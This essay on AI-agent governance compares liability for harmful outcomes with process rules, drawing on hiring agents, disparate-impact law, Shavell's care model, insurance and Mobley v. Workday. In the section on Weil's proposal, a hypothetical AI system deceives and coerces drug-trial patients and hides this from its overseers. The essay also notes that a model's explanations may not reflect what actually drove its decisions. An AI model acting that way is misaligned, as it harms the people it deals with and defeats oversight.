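# Liability for outcomes or rules about process: which governs autonomous AI agents better?

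## Two kinds of rule for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and carries them out without approval of each one. Businesses use agents to write software, handle routine commerce and sort job applicants. Law can restrain agents in two main ways. Outcome-based liability holds someone legally responsible for a harmful result, whatever process led to it. A process rule requires a firm to design, test, document or supervise a system in a set way, and a firm that skips a step breaks the rule even if nobody is harmed. Legal systems commonly use both. The dispute is over which to rely on more when software, rather than an employee, decides how to do a job.

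Hiring is a good example of the difference, because agents already do much of it. Workday (2026), a supplier of personnel software, advertises an agent that finds and grades candidates, books interviews and prepares the interviewers, while a human recruiter decides who moves forward. Keenan Cronyn, a product marketer at Workable, another supplier, describes an agent that asks the employer about the job, then finds, screens and contacts candidates by itself and delivers a scored shortlist. Suppose an employer also lets the agent send the rejections. Two thousand men and two thousand women apply to be warehouse supervisors, and the agent puts forward 10% of the men and 5% of the women.

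Under an outcome rule, the employer must justify that gap or pay. It cannot defend itself by showing that the product came from a reputable supplier or that nobody meant to disadvantage women. Under a process rule, the employer must follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, check the data going in, monitor the agent and keep its logs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the duties that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places on a firm using a high-risk system. Recruitment tools fall into that class, although the duties will not apply before December 2027. Neglecting these duties breaks the law even if men and women advance at the same rate. An employer that fulfils them has complied, at least until its logs give it reason to suspect a problem, at which point the Act requires it to suspend the agent.

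### From strict liability to design mandates

Rules for AI agents can differ in two ways. The first is whether a firm can breach the rule before anyone is harmed, and the second is whether the court or regulator examines the result or the firm's conduct. All four combinations exist, but people often describe the choice as one between rules before harm and liability after it, which combines the two distinctions.

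| | Examines conduct | Examines results |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies before harm** | Required testing, records and human oversight, as in the EU AI Act | A performance standard for approval, as in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which demands at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver |
| **Applies after harm** | Negligence | Strict liability |

Strict liability means liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. It is best known for its use against makers of defective products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces that use to the middle of the twentieth century, when American courts adopted it because injured people had difficulty proving a manufacturer's negligence. The paper considers strict liability a viable path for AI too, but concedes that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) has not gone that way in most contexts and that private insurance may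 absorb unexpected losses more efficiently. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026) that American courts often refuse to call software a "product", on the reasoning that it supplies only information and recommendations. The courts send claimants to negligence law instead. That reasoning looks weaker for an agent that acts on its recommendations, for example by sending rejection letters itself.

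Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United Kingdom, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm and loss. The duty covers only injuries that the defendant could reasonably foresee. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and its owner will not foresee them all. Some are still foreseeable, including the steps the task obviously requires, and more become foreseeable as agents' typical faults become widely known.

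Sex bias in hiring software is arguably common knowledge already. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer and former Biden White House official, describes the best-known case in a 2026 briefing for the Leadership Conference, an advocacy coalition. Bains writes that Amazon trained a recruiting algorithm on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and that the algorithm learned to penalise women's résumés. An employer that bought a screening agent today could hardly call the same fault unimaginable, but it could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it could not have known whether its own agent had it.

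Design mandates stand at the far end of the range because they apply even when no harm has occurred. They are attractive because a regulator can check whether a firm ran a test or filed a document without judging the quality of either. Reed and colleagues also count this as a weakness, because completing the required steps improves safety only to the extent that the regulator guessed correctly which steps would prevent the harm.

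Actual regimes move along the range between the two kinds of rule. European data protection law is outcome-based on paper, and regulators have enforced it that way. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the defence. Yet Reed and colleagues also find that regulators soften such duties in practice by publishing guidance and going easier on firms that follow it. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures when no system of controls can remove every risk. Reed and colleagues estimate that the resulting standard is "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. Comparisons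 of the two kinds of rule should therefore look at how regulators and courts apply them, since an outcome rule on paper can turn into an inquiry about conduct.

### What agents change

A conventional screening program follows a procedure that a person chose. For agents, Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the person, from solution autonomy, which passes to the system. For example, a recruiter asks for ten good supervisors by Friday, and the agent decides where to look, which parts of a résumé to weigh and whom to contact. It revises the plan as information comes in and may enlist other AI systems.

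An AI agent is in some ways like a member of staff, for whom an employer has long been answerable, but its competence is harder to judge than a person's. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Good performance in one setting was a weak guide to performance in the next. An owner also cannot rely on asking an agent for its reasons, because the explanation a language model gives may not match what drove the decision.

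Knowledge of the system's risks is also split among several parties. The developer, the firm that builds and trains a model or system, knows the model's recorded weaknesses but not the jobs employers will use it for. A specialist software firm often adapts the model into a hiring product, and so becomes the developer of the finished system. The deployer is the firm that uses the system for its own business, here the employer. It knows its vacancies and applicants but may not know about the weaknesses the developers found. The user is the recruiter who types in the goal. The applicant has no part in any of these choices.

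Contracts could in theory require suppliers to pass the missing knowledge down the chain, but suppliers guard it as confidential, and some of it does not exist until somebody connects the parts. For example, a model might slightly favour polished prose, a hiring product might give weight to cover letters, and an employer's applicants might mostly write in a second language. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they could screen out people by national origin, and no firm in the chain would have foreseen it.

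Agents pose a problem for negligence law. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law, as it applies to AI, depends on how far the user controls the output and how far the developer can foresee uses and harms. If a court finds that the user of an ordinary chatbot had little control, it can consider the developer's foresight instead. An agent reduces both the user's control and the developer's foresight, so the court may be unable to rely on either.

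The same unpredictability makes process rules hard to write, because somebody has to list the required steps in advance. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and many of the tasks that people give to agents have none. For example, there is no single correct shortlist of ten supervisors. It is also difficult to determine which systems the rules cover, since the Act classifies many of them by intended use and a general office agent has no single intended use. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 partly address this problem by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials, not just in the terms of service.

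Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these facts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that because prediction is limited, more effort should go into remedies after harm, which it says scholars have neglected. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* reads the AI Act as responding to much the same difficulty by requiring firms, before any harm occurs, to assess risks and keep a human watching. Both inferences are reasonable, and unpredictability alone is not a reason to prefer either.

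Strict liability avoids the foreseeability problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw. But someone must still trace the harm to a responsible firm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can manage this when responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. It may also be unfair to hold a firm liable for something it could neither know nor control. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes strict or product liability where the system worked as a bounded tool and a defect caused the harm. Where a person and an AI system had shared the planning over a sustained period, courts would inquire into fault. The paper accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no record of the interaction survives. This division is sensible, but it applies strict liability most clearly to the systems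 that least resemble agents.

### Disparate impact as a test case

Settling these arguments takes evidence, and there is little yet on liability for AI agents. An older kind of outcome rule, the ban on disparate impact, has a longer record. Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in how a neutral practice affects protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex. Several American statutes make it unlawful even without proof of intent.

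The doctrine took shape in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). A power plant in North Carolina required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. The requirements had no demonstrated connection with the work, and they shut out Black applicants at much higher rates than White ones. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

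A claim proceeds in three steps, which the warehouse example can illustrate:

1. The claimant makes a prima facie case, the first showing that obliges the defendant to answer. Here it would consist of the rates of 10% and 5%, a gap wide enough to fail the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US agencies have used.
2. The employer must prove business necessity, meaning that whatever the agent selects for is related to performance in the job.
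3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another way of selecting supervisors that would serve the employer as well with less unequal effects.

Details vary between statutes, including who carries the burden of proof at each step. Similar tests cover housing and credit.

Disparate-impact doctrine suits software because a claimant can begin with the results, without explaining how a model works or what anyone intended. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, sued the company for intentional discrimination and disparate impact. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim and let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Tenants have also used the doctrine to challenge an algorithm that scored rental applicants without properly counting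 their housing vouchers. These systems rank people and do not plan, so it is unclear how far the lessons extend to agents.

The federal government also opposes the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon it as far as possible. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the agency interprets them. The Justice Department's objection is that guidelines holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, regardless of likely intent, push them to discriminate by race to even out the numbers. This is a serious objection to any outcome rule, because a firm can always manage the measure instead of the harm. The EEOC is also close to withdrawing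 its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains.

Disparate impact has two limits as a model for agents. The first is that the business necessity defence makes it less than pure outcome liability. A demolition firm under strict liability must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if the blasting was necessary. An employer with a good job-related reason, however, may keep a practice that produces unequal results unless the claimant finds a better alternative. The court therefore has to examine the employer's reasons and options, which is much of what a court does in a negligence case.

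The other limit is that the harm is a pattern across a group. One rejection proves almost nothing, and Mobley's case becomes persuasive only if many other applicants fared the same way. When an agent pays a forged invoice or deletes a customer's records, the damage happens once and there is no second group for comparison, so the statistical first step has no obvious counterpart. The later steps transfer more readily, because the firm that chose the system must justify it and the injured person can then propose a safer one.

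## How the threat of paying damages changes a firm's choices

Liability can change what a firm does long before anyone sues, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists use a simple model to work out how strong that reason is. In the version that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, x is the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H is the size of the harm. More care lowers the chance of an accident, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is

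x + p(x)H

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. A firm under strict liability pays both parts of the sum, so the cheapest level of care for the firm is also the best for society.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers and update customers' records, and each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will do $100 million of harm to other people. An independent check on the agent's actions would cost $1 million a year and cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million a year. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy the check, because the $1.5 million reduction in expected damages is more than the check costs.

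Many firms don't expect to pay for all of it. Victims may never trace the harm to the firm, or the firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, builds both possibilities into the firm's sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A)

Here q is the chance that the company is held liable for the harm, A is the value of its assets, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. The check now saves the company 1.5% of q × min(H, A), and the company will buy it only if that saving exceeds $1 million.

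| Position of the company | Saving in expected damages | Buys the $1m check? |
|---|---|---|
| Always liable, can pay in full | 1.5% × $100m = $1.5m | Yes |
| Liable with probability 0.3, can pay in full | 0.3 × 1.5% × $100m = $0.45m | No |
| Always liable, assets of $50m | 1.5% × $50m = $0.75m | No |
| Liable with probability 0.3, assets of $50m | 0.3 × 1.5% × $50m = $0.225m | No |

Courts could make up for a low q by multiplying damages by 1/q. Shavell's survey treats this as a sound reason for punitive damages, which are damages above the harm done. With q at 0.3, the award would rise to about $333 million and the expected saving would return to $1.5 million. But the company has to be able to pay the larger award. A company with $100 million in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected saving would stay at $0.45 million. It would need about $222 million in assets for this check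 to be worth buying, and the full $333 million for its incentives to be right in general.

Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If a court would count the check as reasonable care, buying it saves the company the whole $2 million in expected damages. A company with assets of $60 million would save $1.2 million (2% × $60m) and buy the check, whereas under strict liability it would save only $0.9 million (1.5% × $60m) and would not. But the court must work out which precautions were worth their cost and whether the firm took them. Negligence therefore gives a firm little reason to spend on care that leaves no evidence, such as how attentively an employee reads an agent's alerts.

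Negligence also leaves the remaining 0.5% risk with the victims. Suppose the agent brings in $1.2 million a year. The check and the remaining expected harm together cost $1.5 million, so society would be better off without the agent. But the company pays only for the check, so it keeps the agent running. Under strict liability it would stop, because it would have to pay for the remaining harm as well.

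Under a process rule, a firm complies if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the cost of care. If regulators catch one offender in ten, a fine above $10 million is enough to make the company buy the check. The company with assets of $50 million can pay that fine, although the prospect of damages would not have persuaded it to buy the check. Detection also doesn't depend on a victim tracing the harm. But the fine has to be big enough, and legislatures often cap it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable models, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. A firm that cared only about that penalty would never spend more than $1 million to comply.

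This calculation leaves out the size of the harm, so a firm has as much reason to carry out a useless step as a useful one. In Shavell's model, a related problem arises even when every firm complies. The regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. For a company whose agent could do only $20 million of harm, the check costs $1 million but prevents only $0.3 million of expected harm. A company whose agent could do $1 billion of harm ought to spend more than the rule requires, but the rule gives it no reason to.

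### Shavell's four considerations

Neither liability nor regulation works better in every setting. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay damages, whether they might avoid being sued, and administrative cost.

Firms usually know more than officials about their own activities, which favours liability because it lets firms choose their own precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) argues that this holds for frontier AI, since government agencies understand the technology less well than the laboratories that train the models. Firms' advantage in knowledge is probably smaller for agents, since the developer and the deployer each know only part of the risk. Shavell's model also allows for a danger that the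 regulator understands and firms underestimate. Liability then leads even a firm that can pay in full to take too little care, and a required standard can correct the mistake. A regulator that collected incident reports from hundreds of deployers might recognise such a danger, because each deployer sees mainly its own accidents.

A large developer could pay the damages for most accidents, while a small firm running an agent on that developer's model may have almost no assets. As an extreme case, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, consider terrorists who use AI to build weapons and whom no award of damages would deter. One remedy is to hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the risk, as the law holds employers liable for their employees. Another is a tax equal to the expected harm, which in the example would be $2 million a year without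 the check and $0.5 million with it. The company with $50 million could afford either. But Weil notes that nobody can yet measure how much risk a particular decision by an AI laboratory adds, so there is no reliable basis for setting the tax.

A firm is more likely to escape suit when harm is scattered or hard to trace, and harm from agents is often both. The victim of a cyberattack may never discover that an AI system wrote the malicious code, as Schwarcz and Wolff observe. A rejected job applicant rarely learns how the other applicants fared. People who know that an agent harmed them must still show that someone's carelessness was the cause, when even a well-made agent might have made the same error. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the loss by the probability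 that carelessness caused it. A claimant who lost $1 million would receive $400,000 if that probability were 40%. Under the usual test, which requires a probability above 50%, the claimant would receive nothing, and a firm that could count on staying below 50% would have no reason to take care.

Contract terms are a further obstacle for customers. Courts threw out the disclaimers that manufacturers of physical goods once used, but software companies still disclaim all liability in their terms of service, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. If the developer is abroad, the victim may have to establish which country's courts and law apply. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds this problem even in simple cases.

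Liability is cheaper to administer than a process rule when accidents are rare, because money is spent on courts and lawyers only after someone is hurt. If a hundred companies ran the agent in the example without the check, about two a year would cause an accident, whereas a process rule would impose paperwork on all hundred. Each lawsuit is expensive, though. Strict liability avoids arguments about what care was reasonable, but it also brings more claims. Lawsuits also work badly for small losses spread over many people. An agent that overcharges 10,000 customers by $40 each does $400,000 of harm, but no single customer would sue over $40. A regulator could find the error by sampling the agent's logs.

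Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties and that regulation suits many hazards to health and the environment. Agents can cause both kinds of harm. If an agent deletes a client's database, the victim knows at once, the cause is fairly easy to trace, and the deployer can probably pay. Biased screening is more like air pollution, because it affects many people and most of them never find out. Liability might therefore suit one use of an agent and process rules another, even if the model and the deployer are the same.

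### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely on liability even for catastrophes, where the judgment-proof problem is worst. The argument starts from the care model. AI developers take too many risks because other people bear the harm, and the standard remedy is to make developers pay for it. Negligence law does this poorly. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that current law does not count declining to build or deploy the system as one. Negligence law also requires only established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Strict liability would reward a developer for finding better methods.

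American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). An activity qualifies only if it is both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls the second condition ill-advised because it exempts every common activity, no matter how dangerous. Under that condition, the doctrine could apply to developers of AI agents but not to deployers, because few companies train frontier models while many use agents for office work.

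Strict liability alone doesn't help when the harm would bankrupt the firm or destroy the legal system. Weil proposes charging the firm punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million in punitive damages. A solvent company might be able to pay that total, but nobody could collect the full $1 trillion after a catastrophe.

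The example works as a deterrent only if a revealing accident is very likely. If the chance were 10%, a company deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $2 billion. By the same logic as the 1/q multiplier, the award would have to be $20 billion, which many companies could not pay. Weil accepts the general point that the scheme works badly if developers and their insurers expect few such accidents.

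Existing law is also an obstacle to using punitive damages this way. They require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation, and here the multiple is 200. There is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules, but that legislation is the likelier and better route, since a statute would let developers know before the first accident what they will owe.

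Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had given tort law a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worried, among other things, that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits the public. Herbosch is less confident, because much of the benefit of early AI systems goes to future users who do not pay for it, and thinks society should sometimes share the risk. Where a subsidy is available, it seems better than sharing the risk, because it can reward useful work without reducing what firms pay for carelessness, but a legislature has to fund it.

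The punitive award would also depend on a very uncertain estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury had put that chance at 0.02%, punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle which figure is right. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate more reliable.

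Another objection to strict liability is that it can make customers pay twice for the same protection. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. If the firm's liability insurer also covers the injury, customers pay through both their own premiums and higher prices. Strict liability might therefore reduce accidents and still leave people worse off. The objection is strongest for physical injuries and weaker for losses that few people insure, such as missing out on a job because of a faulty screening agent.

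Perhaps the most troubling objection is that firms might prevent the smaller accidents that would reveal a catastrophic risk without reducing the risk itself. Weil acknowledges this, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger one. That limit is sensible, but juries would have another difficult question to decide. Some harms would also fall outside liability. If one laboratory's published model helps its rivals catch up, and a third company then neglects safety to stay ahead, no court would make the first laboratory pay for the resulting accident.

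### Whether insurers will cover AI agents

The third part of Weil's plan is compulsory insurance, and the required coverage rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A talk advertised for February 2026 still combined this with strict liability and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026). A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. This would bring in a more cautious decision-maker and help to solve the judgment-proof problem.

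The insurance would have to be compulsory, because the company with $50 million in assets would otherwise choose to go without it. If it is uninsured and skips the check, it expects to pay $1 million a year in damages. If it buys both the check and full cover priced at expected claims, it pays $1 million for the check and $0.5 million for the cover, or $1.5 million in total. If the law requires full cover, cover without the check would cost $2 million, so the company buys the check.

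This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has the check. If every customer pays the same premium, the check costs $1 million and saves the company nothing. Economists call the resulting loss of caution moral hazard, and Shavell notes that it can be serious enough to justify banning liability insurance instead of requiring it.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers would struggle to cover AI agents. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers had little data, because most victims did not have to disclose attacks, and that a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a firm that improved its defences often got no reduction in its premium. After an attack, the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards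 had been in place, in case the information came out in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly to be at least as hard to insure. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to collect data on them.

Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although it did not fund the research. He argues that competition and overconfidence make developers least careful about these risks, and that this is where an insurer could do most to make them more careful. He does not expect the ordinary market to produce this result. The law would need to impose a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a single specialised insurer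 that the developers own jointly, and ban developers from meeting it through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The record of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that insurers would make agents safer without some such intervention, but Trout's design is untried for AI.

Some insurers are now moving to exclude AI harms. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for almost any use or development of AI in policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more insurers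 were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many had put them into policies.

Insurers still cover some AI risks despite the exclusions. Older policies that never mention AI may still cover it, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists cyber, technology-error and property policies that may cover some AI losses. Several start-ups now help insurers price AI risks or offer dedicated cover, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Insurers first wrote policies that didn't mention the risk, then excluded it, and then sold separate cover for it.

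The effect of an exclusion on safety depends on the firm's assets. A company that can pay $100 million from its own funds becomes more careful when it loses its cover, because it now bears the whole loss. If a company worth $50 million loses its cover, the check again saves it only $0.75 million, and its victims can recover at most half their losses.

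## Who answers for what an agent does

Shavell's model assumes that a particular firm will face the claim after an accident. With AI agents, a court first has to work out which firm that is. An AI agent cannot own property, pay damages or be a defendant, so a court must attribute its acts to a person or a company, as Solicitors Journal points out in a comparison of recent British and Singaporean work. Lawyers also use "agent" for a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal, but an AI agent is not an agent in that sense.

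### Routes from the software to a firm

The simplest approach is to treat whatever the agent does as the deployer's own act. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, the driver contracted with the company that ran the car park, and the machine was only the means of making the contract. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that follows its instructions, because the agent is carrying out the intention of whoever gave them. This reasoning is harder to apply when the agent departs from its instructions, because the deployer then neither intended the act nor knew about it. A law that forbids a result regardless of intent avoids this problem, but much of contract and tort law depends on what someone knew or intended.

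The Singapore Court of Appeal faced an early version of this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades should not stand because B2C2 knew they were a mistake, but no human at B2C2 had taken part in them. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake and upheld the trades. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader, seeing what had happened, would have recognised a gross error. The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent, which may make choices its programmer never contemplated. A court could still apply the minority's test, but contracts would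 be less certain because the court would decide afterwards what was commercially reasonable.

A second route is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. The doctrine requires somebody to have committed a wrong, which software cannot do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, therefore finds it difficult to apply directly to AI, according to Solicitors Journal. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but an agent that works alone leaves fewer human acts that could have been careless. If a recruiter sets up a screening agent properly and leaves it to run, the employer may have no employee's wrong to answer for.

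Two related doctrines could fill part of the gap. A court could borrow from the law of agency and ask whether the deployer had authorised what the AI agent did, although that test would also be hard to apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions. The other doctrine concerns "non-delegable" duties, which stay with an organisation even when it hands the work to someone else, as a hospital's duty to its patients can. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement.

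Product liability, the best-known form of strict liability, usually falls on the developer. The claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In the UK, it mostly covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Singapore's version is narrower, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Even where the law covers software, the claimant has to identify the defect. Unlike a brake that fails, an agent that takes a damaging step may be working as designed, because its purpose is to choose its own steps. The claimant would then have to argue that a safer design was available, which is close to arguing negligence.

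### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law has gone further than most in attributing software's decisions to a firm, by treating the supplier as a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. His complaint says he has applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs since 2017. One, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract job he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

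Workday's customers put its platform on their own websites to collect, process and screen applications. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley alleges that the tools rely on biased training data, that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on the tests, and that no applicant can advance without getting past the algorithms. Workday denies discriminating. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications.

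Mobley sued for race discrimination under Title VII, age discrimination under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and disability discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Dates up to the end of 2025 come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and later dates come from accounts of the individual orders.

| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
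| February 2023 | Mobley sues Workday |
| January 2024 | Judge Rita Lin dismisses the complaint but lets him file a new one |
| July 2024 | Lin rules that Workday could be liable as its customers' legal agent |
| May 2025 | Lin lets Mobley notify other older applicants so that they can join the age claim |
| March 2026 | Lin confirms that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age, and dismisses the California claims with permission to amend |
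| June 2026 | Lin allows the amended California claims and a new disability theory |

Mobley's first complaint failed partly because he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains. If the tools had only applied rules that each employer wrote, it would have been hard to attribute the rejections to Workday.

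In response to the second complaint, Workday argued mainly that the statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Courts elsewhere had held legal agents liable when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them, and rejecting applicants is such a function.

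Lin reasoned that it made no difference whether a person or a program performed the function. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly supplies a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer accepted that employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about it, so apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as a legal agent.

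The ruling does not make every software company liable. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program takes no part in the decision. An AI agent that plans a search and rejects candidates itself is even less like a spreadsheet than the tools Mobley describes, so autonomy strengthens the case for holding the supplier liable under this theory, although it weakens the case for vicarious liability. The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable, because an employer that buys a hiring product has not obviously delegated anything to the company that trained a general-purpose model. The theory also rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not directly help a business whose database an agent had deleted.

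By June 2026 three more applicants had joined the case, and the plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act did not protect people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected this because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from its California headquarters. She also ruled that the company's liability under the Act does not depend on its customers' liability. The California Supreme Court had held in 2023 that a legal agent answers directly for its own part in the regulated activity, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claimants suing a supplier with many customers therefore need not prove a separate case against each employer.

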